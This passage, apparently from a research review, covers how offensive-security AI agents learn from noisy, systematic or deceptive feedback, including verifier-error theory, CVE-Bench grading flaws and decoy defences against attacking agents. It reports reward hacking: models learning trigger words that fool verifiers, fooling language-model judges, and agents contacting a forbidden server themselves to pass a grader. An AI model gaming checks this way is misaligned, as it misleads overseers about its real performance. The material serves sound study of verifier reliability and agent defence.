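One reply to the argument is that its third premise is often false. A success-or-failure verdict carries at most one bit of information on average, but a trace may run to thousands of words, and one useful difference between two traces is enough to tell their causes apart.

Zhu and Pu's other results support this. With the full log, the five models found the fault's exact starting step in 34% to 97% of cases. When Zhu and Pu cut the logs down to the generic fields that fit common logging standards, such as event names, tool calls and statuses, the models still detected almost every failure but found the starting step at most 0.5% of the time.

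Hiding only the record of which reference each component had chosen reduced accuracy to zero for all five models. Without that record, the two logs in each pair were identical, so a model that gave the same answer to both could be right about only one, which limited accuracy to 50%. The models did worse than that because, in 98% of cases, they named the later step at which the wrong reference took effect.

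More detailed logs don't guarantee a good diagnosis either. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a benchmark of real failures by teams of agents, with much fuller logs than usual. When Zhu and Pu ran their five models on 218 of these failures, the models found the decisive step only 10% to 24% of the time, and never when the contents of the logs were hidden.

In the silent server example, this argument works much better for the agent's own mistakes than for events on the other side. The trace records every command, so if the request never arrived because the agent mistyped the address, a careful reader can find the typo. But if a filter dropped the request and sent nothing back, the trace may contain no sign of it.

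### Proposing the next probe

A diagnosis can also end with a proposed test, which is often the most useful thing a diagnoser can do. The limit still applies to the original trace, because the test adds a new observation.

A good probe gets a different reply under each candidate cause. Xu and Yu suggest following (−2)² with (−3)², because the two mistakes then give −9 and −6. The similar-looking (−2)³ is a poor choice because a pupil who misplaces the minus sign still gets the correct answer, −8. With the server, the agent could send an ordinary request that no filter should block. A reply would suggest that a filter blocked the earlier request, and no reply would suggest a connection problem.

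Real probes are less reliable than the one in the game. If a probe points to the right cause nine times in ten, one result raises an agent's confidence from 50% to 90%, and a second, independent result that agrees raises it to about 99%. These figures also assume that the replies are not faked, and the owner of a defended system may have arranged false ones.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) applies the same idea to the agent itself. Its probes are small executable tests, each with an environment, an instruction, a program that checks the result and a reference solution. In one example, an agent computes a total but stops without saving the required report. The system records an explanation of the failure, builds and validates a related task in a "sibling environment", and runs the same agent there to see whether the error recurs. This helps distinguish a recurring error from a one-off. It doesn't show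 what an unfamiliar server did with a request, because the developer has to be able to build the environment and check the answer.

### Remembering what earlier scans found

Probing helps an agent little if it forgets the results. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) compared several kinds of memory in a simulated network. They trained neural network policies from scratch, without a language model. Each episode generated a new network of five to eight machines, and the policy had to gain full control of two of them. Each scan lost 1 point and each attack lost 3, while each target machine was worth 100.

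The policy saw only the result of its latest action, so a machine's operating system appeared after a scan and was no longer visible at the next step. The simulator itself also hid feedback by showing 0 both for a service that a scan had found to be absent and for a service that the policy had never looked for.

All five policies used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. One had no memory, one saw its last few observations, and one saw a running record of everything it had found so far. The other two used networks that learn what to remember, an LSTM and a Transformer-XL. Simon and colleagues allowed 250 trials to find good settings for each policy, then trained each one with five random seeds.

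The running record earned the highest reward and reached its final performance after about 1 million training steps, compared with 2 million for the Transformer-XL and 4 million for the others. The policy without memory took many more actions to finish an episode.

Three of the versions finished in about the same number of actions, 15 to 20 on average, but they behaved very differently. The policy with the running record scanned first and then chose a matching attack. The Transformer-XL policy tried one attack after another without scanning. That can work here because there are only four possible initial attacks per machine and the simulator reports whether each one succeeded. Trying attacks in turn would reveal much less against a server that never responds to any attempt.

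A 0 from a scan and a 0 from no scan look the same in the observations, so they still look the same in the running record. This was probably less serious because the simulator is small. It has only two possible services, and few machines run both, so finding one usually rules out the other.

Simon and colleagues also trained the best version on just four fixed networks. It scored 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. The version trained on changing networks scored 167 on both familiar and new networks. With only four networks, the same scan always gives the same result, so the policy can memorise which actions work and never learn to gather information.

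### Training with information the agent will not have

The developer of a training server can check its internal logs to see whether a filter dropped the request. Researchers call this privileged information because it is available during training but not when the agent is in use. The developer can give it to a teacher or directly to the agent. Hu and colleagues give it to the agent by adding recovery hints to generic errors during training, then remove the hints for evaluation.

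In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe how it works. The student first attempts the task without the extra information. The teacher gets the same task plus, for example, a reference solution or an execution error. It then goes through the student's attempt and, at each token (a word or part of a word), computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. Training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities, which at position n is

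$$D_n = \sum_{v} p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v. Unlike GRPO, this gives a separate signal for every token, and it can do so even when every rollout fails. *PR-OPD* (2026) lists several methods that train tool-using agents this way, with a teacher that reads a written skill the agent will not see later.

The student risks learning to act as if it had the information. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Poisoned Doors. One door has a code lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and the rest hide a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it. The student can't see the difference, so it learns to open an unlocked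 door at random. With four doors, this earns −2/3 on average, while learning the code would earn 1.

Weihs and colleagues prove that a student that imitates perfectly ends up with the average of the teacher's behaviour over all the states that look the same to the student:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \mid s \text{ looks like } o\right]$$

In the game with the silent server, a teacher that can read the internal log always picks the right repair and never probes. If the filter causes 60% of the failures, the student learns to change the input 60% of the time and fix the connection the other 40%. It is then right in 52% of rounds, compared with 60% if it always changed the input. It also never learns to probe, because the teacher never needed to.

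Language models have a related problem. Robert and Qader review experiments by Kaur and colleagues in which privileged information made reasoning models up to 17% worse, in relative terms. A teacher model that is given the answer doesn't need to check it, so it assigns lower probabilities to words like "wait" and "maybe", and the student model stops doing the checking that goes with those words. The same information helped models that do not reason at length before answering. This evidence comes from mathematics, so the effect on agents could be much larger or smaller.

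The kind of information also matters. In another experiment that Robert and Qader discuss, a stronger model taught a weaker one. The weaker model scored 63.0 on an exam benchmark when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints about the steps. Robert and Qader take from earlier work in robotics the rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use. For example, a driving program that saw the exact layout of a scene could teach one that had only a camera, because the camera image contained the same information. So telling a teacher that a filter dropped the request is reasonable if the agent will be able to find this out with a probe, and risky otherwise.

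Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, uses an extra network during training to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations alone. The student imitates the teacher in states where the network predicts correctly and learns from the reward elsewhere. ADVISOR beat pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two across a range of simulated tasks. In the silent server example, it would stop the student from copying repairs it has no way to choose between, but the student would still have to try the probe by chance before the reward could reinforce it.

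## Wrong feedback: random and systematic errors in the reward

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the verifier is always right. Real verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a success verdict on a rollout that failed, as when the verifier for the test server accepts a string that merely resembles the secret one. A false negative is a failure verdict on a rollout that succeeded, as when the verifier rejects the right string because of a stray space at the end.

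The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed rollouts that the verifier accepts. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful rollouts that it rejects, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share that it accepts. Youden's index, J, combines them:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that decides by coin toss or accepts everything, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

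### How J sets the direction of learning

Rad and colleagues used J to work out how a faulty reward affects GRPO. Their argument has four steps, in which p is the chance that a rollout really succeeds.

1. The verifier rewards a rollout with probability q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, which simplifies to FPR + Jp.
2. The standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Subtracting the mean and dividing by σ gives a correct rollout an average advantage of J(1 − p)/σ and an incorrect one an average advantage of −Jp/σ.
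3. The gap between these two averages is J/σ. Since σ is positive, the sign of J decides which kind of rollout GRPO makes more likely.
4. Putting the advantages into the weight update gives the rate at which the success rate changes:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Suppose a quarter of rollouts succeed, and the verifier accepts 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Then J is 0.7, and the average advantage is +1.08 for a correct rollout and −0.36 for an incorrect one. The model learns because J and everything else on the right-hand side are positive. When J is zero, both averages are zero, and the success rate changes only through random variation between groups. When J is negative, incorrect rollouts get a positive average advantage, and the model gets worse at the task.

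According to Rad and colleagues, noise slows training when J is above zero, but the success rate still climbs towards 100%. They estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps at a J of 0.5.

This conclusion depends on several simplifications. The model treats each task separately and assumes small updates averaged over many rollouts, so it leaves out the all-fail groups that stall GRPO in practice. It also assumes a success rate above zero and omits the penalty that many training set-ups use to keep the trained model close to its starting version. With that penalty, training settles at a success rate below 100%, and a lower J reduces that rate further. Most importantly, the model assumes that the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether a rollout is correct.

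To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight. They ran each program against unit tests to get the true verdict, then randomly flipped verdicts at chosen rates. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs per setting. The untrained model scored about 12.8%.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
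|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J. The other half of the claim, that noisy runs eventually reach the same result as the clean run, is still open. All the noisy runs were behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues don't say whether they would have caught up.

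The two runs with a J of 0.3 also had different results, and the formula helps explain why. At a success rate of 12.8%, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives. The run with only false negatives should therefore initially learn about 2.3 times as fast as the other.

### When success is rare

Suppose an agent succeeds on 1% of its rollouts, and its verifier has no false negatives and a false-positive rate of 2%. J is 0.98, which looks close to perfect. Out of 10,000 rollouts, the verifier correctly rewards the 100 successes. It also rewards 2% of the 9,900 failures, which is another 198. Only about a third of the rewarded rollouts are real successes. In general,

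$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rewarded}) = \frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

In the table, the verifier stays the same and only the agent's success rate varies. The last column compares GRPO's speed with its speed under a perfect verifier, using Rad and colleagues' formula.

| True success rate | Rewarded rollouts that are real | GRPO speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% |
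| 10% | 85% | 91% |
| 5% | 72% | 84% |
| 1% | 34% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 22% |

Random errors in the reward slow GRPO down, but it still moves in the right direction. A typical wrong approach earns a reward 2% of the time and a penalty the other 98%, so on average GRPO makes it less likely. Imitation has no penalties to offset the false rewards, because it trains only on rewarded rollouts. At a 1% success rate, about two thirds of its training set would be failures labelled as successes. An agent that stores its successes in memory has the same problem, and any lesson it writes down from a false success will explain something that never happened.

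A search that stops at the first success is also vulnerable to false positives. Fan and colleagues' CyberEvolver makes up to sixteen rollouts per target and stops when the verifier accepts one. If the verifier had a 2% false-positive rate, independent across rollouts, a search like this would report success on 28% of the targets it could never solve.

For these methods, a stricter verifier can be better even when its J is much lower. Suppose a developer tightens the verifier so that it rejects half of the real successes but accepts only 0.1% of the failures. J falls from 0.98 to 0.50, but at a 1% success rate, the share of rewarded rollouts that are real successes rises from 34% to 83%. According to the formula, even GRPO would learn slightly faster with the stricter verifier.

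If the errors are independent, checking each success twice would cut the false-positive rate to 0.04% and raise the share of reported successes that are real to 96%. The second check adds nothing if the false positives come from a bug that produces the same result every time.

Even when a verifier correctly accepts an answer, that answer may be a poor example to imitate. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) sampled 2,000 answers to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had Claude judge the reasoning, which it found flawed in about 26% of the correct answers. A verifier that checks only the final answer is right to accept these, but a model trained to imitate them will copy the flaws.

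### How much random noise training can tolerate

Some models can learn despite a lot of random error in the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with no rewards flipped. When they flipped the rewards for half the questions, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

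In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions flipped. J was 0.4, so according to the theory it should have learned, and faster than the Qwen model did with 40% flipped. The theory can't explain this because it doesn't distinguish between models.

Some of the tolerance to wrong rewards may come from training on problems that the model has already seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on arithmetic problems it had not seen before. The model improved steadily with correct rewards and only slightly and unstably with random ones, while inverted rewards made its performance collapse quickly. A good score on a well-known benchmark after training with noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the reward.

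The training set-up also matters. In another study in the survey, independent random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers had left out a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 of those points in a short test.

### What "good enough" means

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. The untrained model scored 0.487, and training with noise-free rewards raised the score to 0.890. With noise rates of up to 20%, the score stayed within 1 percentage point of 0.890. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

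These results depend on how the team added the noise. In the main experiment, they flipped the results of all the rollouts in a group together. If r is the flip rate, the group keeps its advantages with probability 1 − r and gets exactly the opposite ones with probability r. The average is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'_i] = (1-2r)\,A_i$$

which points the right way for any flip rate below 50%. A flipped group pushes the model in the wrong direction, but the unflipped groups outvote it.

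Flipping the rewards of individual rollouts, rather than whole groups, distorts the comparison within a group. At a 10% flip rate, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with individual flips, compared with 0.900 when no rewards were flipped. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

The difference could be much larger on hard tasks. Suppose that all eight rollouts in a group fail and the verifier gives only success or failure. If it flips the whole group together, it accepts all eight, so every advantage is still zero and the error does no harm. If it flips each rollout separately with a 10% chance, 57% of these groups will contain at least one false success. When there is exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had really succeeded.

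Plesner and colleagues do not claim that 20% noise is a safe threshold, because the confidence interval at that level runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They drew the noise afresh each time a problem came up, so no mistake persisted. They also did not add noise to the penalty for badly formatted answers, so the model still received some correct feedback even at a 50% flip rate. Scores on graduate-level science questions were similar with and without noise (0.603 at a 30% flip rate, 0.600 without), but each setting was run only once.

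Their other, less encouraging experiment replaced the unit tests with a judge, a language model that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. There was only one run per judge, but this is what one would expect if the model had learned to get higher scores from the judge instead of writing better code.

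An imperfect verifier can be good enough when its mistakes are random and do not repeat. This is useful for noisy labels or flaky tests, but it doesn't cover a verifier that makes the same mistake every time.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, once we know whether an output is correct, the chance of a wrong verdict does not depend on anything else about the task or the output. An error is systematic if that chance does depend on something else, such as the output's format or a particular word. A model can learn to cause systematic errors, even ones no opponent designed, but not random ones.

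The team trained two models to add and subtract long decimals. They chose this task because a program can check every answer exactly, so they always knew the true accuracy. They introduced errors into the reward, one kind at a time. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each trained model solved on a single attempt.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
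| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B finished well below the score it reached with an error-free verifier when half of its right answers were rejected. Systematic false negatives were also fairly harmless, because the model can avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so its false-negative rate started close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then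 improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted answers within 10% of the right one, it was accepting almost every rollout by about step 50. Training then plateaued for lack of gradient, as it does when every rollout in a group fails, but the recorded success rate was close to 100%.

The two trigger words had very different effects because of what came with them. One model learned to put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working, while the other learned to write "python" with something that looked like code, followed by a made-up result. Training rewarded the second model's habit until it could solve hardly any problems.

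Gupta and Joshi report similar collapses with verifiers that nobody had sabotaged. In one study, generic opening phrases could fool a language-model judge, and after training against it, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Some systematic false positives are less harmful. One team trained a model on Python problems whose unit tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points. Answer-matching programs for mathematics mostly make the milder mistake of rejecting correct answers. They reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average and accept very few wrong ones. Language-model judges tend to make the opposite mistake. One judge accepted 34% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16% of right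 ones.

### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

The "python" verifier never rejected a correct answer, so its true-positive rate was 100% throughout and J could not fall below zero. The theory predicted that the model would learn or, at worst, drift. The model collapsed instead because the verifier's errors depended on what the output contained, which the theory assumes does not happen.

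An error rate measured before training describes the outputs of the untrained model. If few of them contain the trigger, the error rate is low and J is close to 1, but the error rate rises as training makes the trigger more common. Egashira and colleagues also found that models ended up less accurate when the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer than when it accepted them on both sides. This happened even though the one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. One-sided errors probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

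Two other quantities predicted the outcome better. One is how often the untrained model produces the trigger. The other is what Egashira and colleagues call the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[A^*(y) \,\middle|\, y \text{ contains } t\right]$$

Here t is the trigger, y is an output, and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would have given. C(t) is negative if outputs with the trigger tend to be wrong. The researchers trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

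| Trigger phrase | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" appears in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly instead of answering. "Let me verify" was just as bad a sign but less common, and it disappeared before the model came to rely on it. The other two phrases tend to accompany correct reasoning, so the model kept solving many problems, but the reward gave it little incentive to improve further.

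This is worrying for hard tasks, where almost any shortcut will be more common than real success. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of rollout all earn the reward, GRPO tends to converge on the kind that was most common at the start. Suppose 1% of rollouts really succeed, and another 2% share a flaw that the verifier always accepts. J is again 0.98. But the flawed rollouts are twice as common as the real successes, so in this model GRPO would converge on them, and the true success rate would fall towards zero, whereas it would rise if the errors were random and J were the same.

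Training for longer does not fix this, but occasional access to a reliable checker can. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on one step in ten, the models that had plateaued mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

These results come from simple arithmetic with errors that the researchers planted. The same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model and with two other training algorithms, but not always in a different kind of starting model. A version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. Developers therefore can't judge a verifier without considering the model that will train against it.

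### Grading faults in CVE-Bench

Security benchmarks have had both kinds of false positive. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found grading flaws in seven. They also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which some of them had helped to build.

One fault was in the grading of attacks that make a database pause. The grader searched the database's log for the command that causes the pause and counted a match as a success. But a command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass without carrying out the attack. Zhu and colleagues found that this check overstated performance by 32.5%. The new check requires the agent to retrieve specific data from the database. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, reports that the repair affected nine of the 40 tasks.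 Nine tasks could change the overall score by at most 22.5 percentage points, so the 32.5% figure probably describes only part of the benchmark.

Another group of tasks required the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, and agents found that they could contact it themselves. The developers noticed because an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this purpose, kept passing one of the harder tasks. The fix changed three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%. Two other tasks had counted a failed login as a success.

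These are systematic errors that an agent can trigger. An agent trained against the old log check would probably have learned to get the command into the log, which is much easier than making the attack work.

The start-up race that Fan and colleagues found, in which the grader counted WordPress's own setup changes as a successful attack, depended by contrast on timing, so the same rollout could pass on one run and fail on the next. The agent's commands did not cause the error, so a model could learn little from it to exploit. If the race affected a whole group, all eight rollouts would be scored as successes and GRPO would change nothing. It would do more harm to a search like CyberEvolver, which would stop at the first false success and record the target as solved. CVE-Bench 2.0 had already fixed a race of this kind, but Fan and colleagues used version 2.1 and still had to correct the timing.

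Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find some of these faults, because on most tasks any success it gets is a false positive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, and the grader counted leaving everything unchanged as correct. The same test might have exposed the start-up race.

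It would not have exposed the log check, which rewarded a specific action. Finding such faults requires reading the traces of rewarded rollouts, which takes little work when success is rare. In the example with a 1% success rate and 2% false positives, a batch of 1,000 rollouts would contain about 30 rewarded ones, about 20 of them false positives.

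## Deceptive feedback: environments that mislead on purpose

The grading faults in CVE-Bench were accidents, but a server's owner can also make it return false results on purpose. For example, a test server could answer any suspicious request with a string that looks just like the secret one. The verifier would reject the string when the agent submitted it. To the agent, the attack would seem to have worked and only the submission to have failed.

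Deceptive feedback depends on the agent's actions because the opponent is trying to steer the agent. A decoy is any fake item used to do this, such as a file, a password or a web page, while a honeypot is a whole fake system.

### Why more attempts don't help

If a server's replies are wrong 20% of the time, at random and independently, the majority of nine replies is wrong only 2% of the time. But if the server returns a planted string whenever a request looks like an attack, nine such requests will all return that string.

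Suppose each reply to action a equals the true value v(a), plus a distortion b(a), plus random noise with standard deviation s. The average of n replies then has

$$\text{expected value } v(a) + b(a), \qquad \text{standard error } \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

More attempts shrink the noise and leave the distortion untouched, so the agent becomes more confident in the wrong value.

A systematic bug distorts feedback in a fixed way. An opponent can distort it most for the actions that matter most to the agent, and can change the distortion when the agent changes its approach. Someone who knows that a verifier has J below zero can still use it by reversing its verdicts, but this fails if an opponent decides which verdicts are false.

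### The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how badly false rewards can hurt a learner. In their model, each state s of the world has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent sees only

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

where the corruption function C_s can turn the true reward into any other. One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Regret here is the true reward that the agent misses compared with the best policy for that world.

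The theorem assumes that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then for any policy π,

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\pi')$$

where Reg is the regret in the worst possible world. However clever the agent is, its worst case is at least half as bad as that of the worst policy there is. The proof pairs each world with its mirror image:

1. Take any world and replace every true reward r with 1 − r. Adjust the corruption so that the agent sees exactly the same rewards as before.
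2. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns G in true reward over t steps in the first world, it earns t − G in the mirror world.
3. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the first world. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror world the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
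4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

The robot cannot tell from its observations whether the shower reading is false and the reward for baking cakes is genuine, or the other way round.

The theorem concerns rewards, so it applies to an agent that judges its own success from the target's responses, as agents on unfamiliar systems often must, but not to one that learns from a reliable verifier.

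An agent can still do badly when the amount of corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues also considered worlds in which only a few states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. In these worlds, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The agent cannot learn which states are corrupt, so it settles on the one that looks best, which may be corrupt.

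It helps if the agent can learn about one state while in another, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being there, so it can't check a corrupt state's reward against observations from other states. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can check each state from one known to be safe. It can also learn them by majority vote if it can observe each state from more than 2q states, at most q of which are corrupt.

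Without such checks, an agent can limit the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and under the same generous assumptions about the world, its average regret is at most about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with four good tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learner's observed reward averaged 0.92, but its true reward averaged 0.01. The best quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.77, though the best result was only 0.38 when the grid had one good tile.

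A defended computer system is a harder case. Quantilising works when good states far outnumber corrupt ones, and an owner who can easily add decoys controls that ratio. The model also assumes that the corruption never changes and that the agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues left both assumptions as open questions, and modern decoys violate them.

### AgentTrap: 48 runs per defence

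*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested decoys on eight publicly available penetration-testing agents. Each agent was paired with two models, and each pair ran three times under each defence, for a total of 48 runs per defence. The test application had a real weakness at one address and a decoy at another, and the agent succeeded if it retrieved a flag through the real weakness.

The static decoy always returned the same false response. The other two used a language model to write replies that fitted the conversation so far, and eventually requested an API key (the password an agent uses to reach its model) as if the attack required one. The "fixed escalation" decoy made this request after three interactions, while AgentTrap waited until the agent's behaviour showed that it was pursuing the false lead.

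| Defence | Runs that reached the real flag | Runs that gave up an API key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 | – |
| Static decoy | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Fixed escalation | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

Two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, account for most of the effect. All nine captured keys came from them, and their successes fell from 11 of 12 runs to 5. The other six agents went from 35 of 36 to 33, a change that could easily be due to chance.

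The samples are too small to rank the defences. AgentTrap lowered the success rate of five of the 16 agent-model pairs and raised none (sign test, p = 0.06). PentestGPT, another of the agents, reached the flag in two of six runs against the static decoy and four of six against AgentTrap, although agents overall succeeded less often against AgentTrap. Wang, Yu and Sun plan many more repeats.

According to the execution traces, two things protected an agent's key. In AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT, all running on Claude models, the model recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Strix ran its tools in a sandbox without access to the key, so it could not have disclosed the key even if the model had believed the decoy. CAI's prompt included an instruction to check replies for malicious content, but CAI still disclosed its key in five of six runs because the request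 looked like an ordinary part of the attack. Six of the nine disclosed keys came from runs on the smaller "Flash" version of DeepSeek-V4 and three from the "Pro" version.

The effects of model and scaffold are hard to separate here because no agent ran on both Claude and DeepSeek models. Two other agents, pentest-ai and PentAGI, used the same DeepSeek models as CAI and also kept their keys. Neither explanation covers them.

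### When a decoy succeeds

Static decoys had no measurable effect in a larger experiment. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, gave four models three attempts to exploit each of 15 CVE-Bench applications. The models succeeded on 29 of the 60 model-application pairs with no defence, and on 29 with 13 kinds of static decoy in place. Judging by the traces, the agent ignored six of the 13 because they had nothing to do with what it was trying, dropped five after one or two checks, and passed over the last two because it already had a better lead.

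AgentSnare builds its decoys during the attack instead. When the agent looks at a part of the fake system that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes it to fit what the agent has done so far. A second program records every invented fact so that later replies agree with earlier ones. With this defence, the models exploited none of the 60 pairs, although the real application remained open to them throughout. They claimed to have completed the task 724 times, and 648 of these claims (89.5%) rested on evidence from the decoy.

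Warning the agent helps against familiar decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an agent called Rouxii recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19% without them. The warning helped much less against AgentSnare. Rouxii based 77.6% of its claims on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5% for an unwarned agent on the same model, GPT-5.4. But Rouxii made more claims overall, so more of them relied on decoys (236 against 166), and it still exploited nothing.

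Some decoys let an agent's attack succeed, but on a copy of the target. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a router sends any client it identifies as an attacker to an isolated copy of the application. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, compromised 15 of 20 new test applications without this defence and none with the basic version of it. In 12 of the 20, its attack worked on the copy. A trace from one of those runs contains a real vulnerability and a working method, and is wrong only about which machine was attacked.

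An agent that already has a working route may never touch a decoy. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, ran a 9.7-billion-parameter model against a server that leaked a genuine key and had decoys nearby. In both runs with decoys, the model took the real key and finished in six requests. Ghifiardi then compared defences using a 4-billion-parameter model. It stole the protected records in all 20 sessions with the leak present and in none of 20 once the leak was closed. When a fake key replaced the leak, the model again stole no records in 20 sessions, so the decoy prevented no more theft than closing the leak did, though it identified the attacker in 19 sessions. In a separate trial, a legitimate agent that already had the right key picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access.

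### Training among decoys

All of these results describe what agents do during a run. They don't show what an agent would learn from training on such runs.

In the clearest example of training, Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model for the defender, AgentSnare's decoy writer. They had a model propose several false replies to each move by a simulated attacker, simulated the attacker's next moves after each reply, and kept the reply that most often led it to continue exploring the decoy. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 24,807 of these choices. In a test, a different attacker exploited six of 15 applications when they were undefended, three when the untrained writer defended them, and none when the trained writer did.

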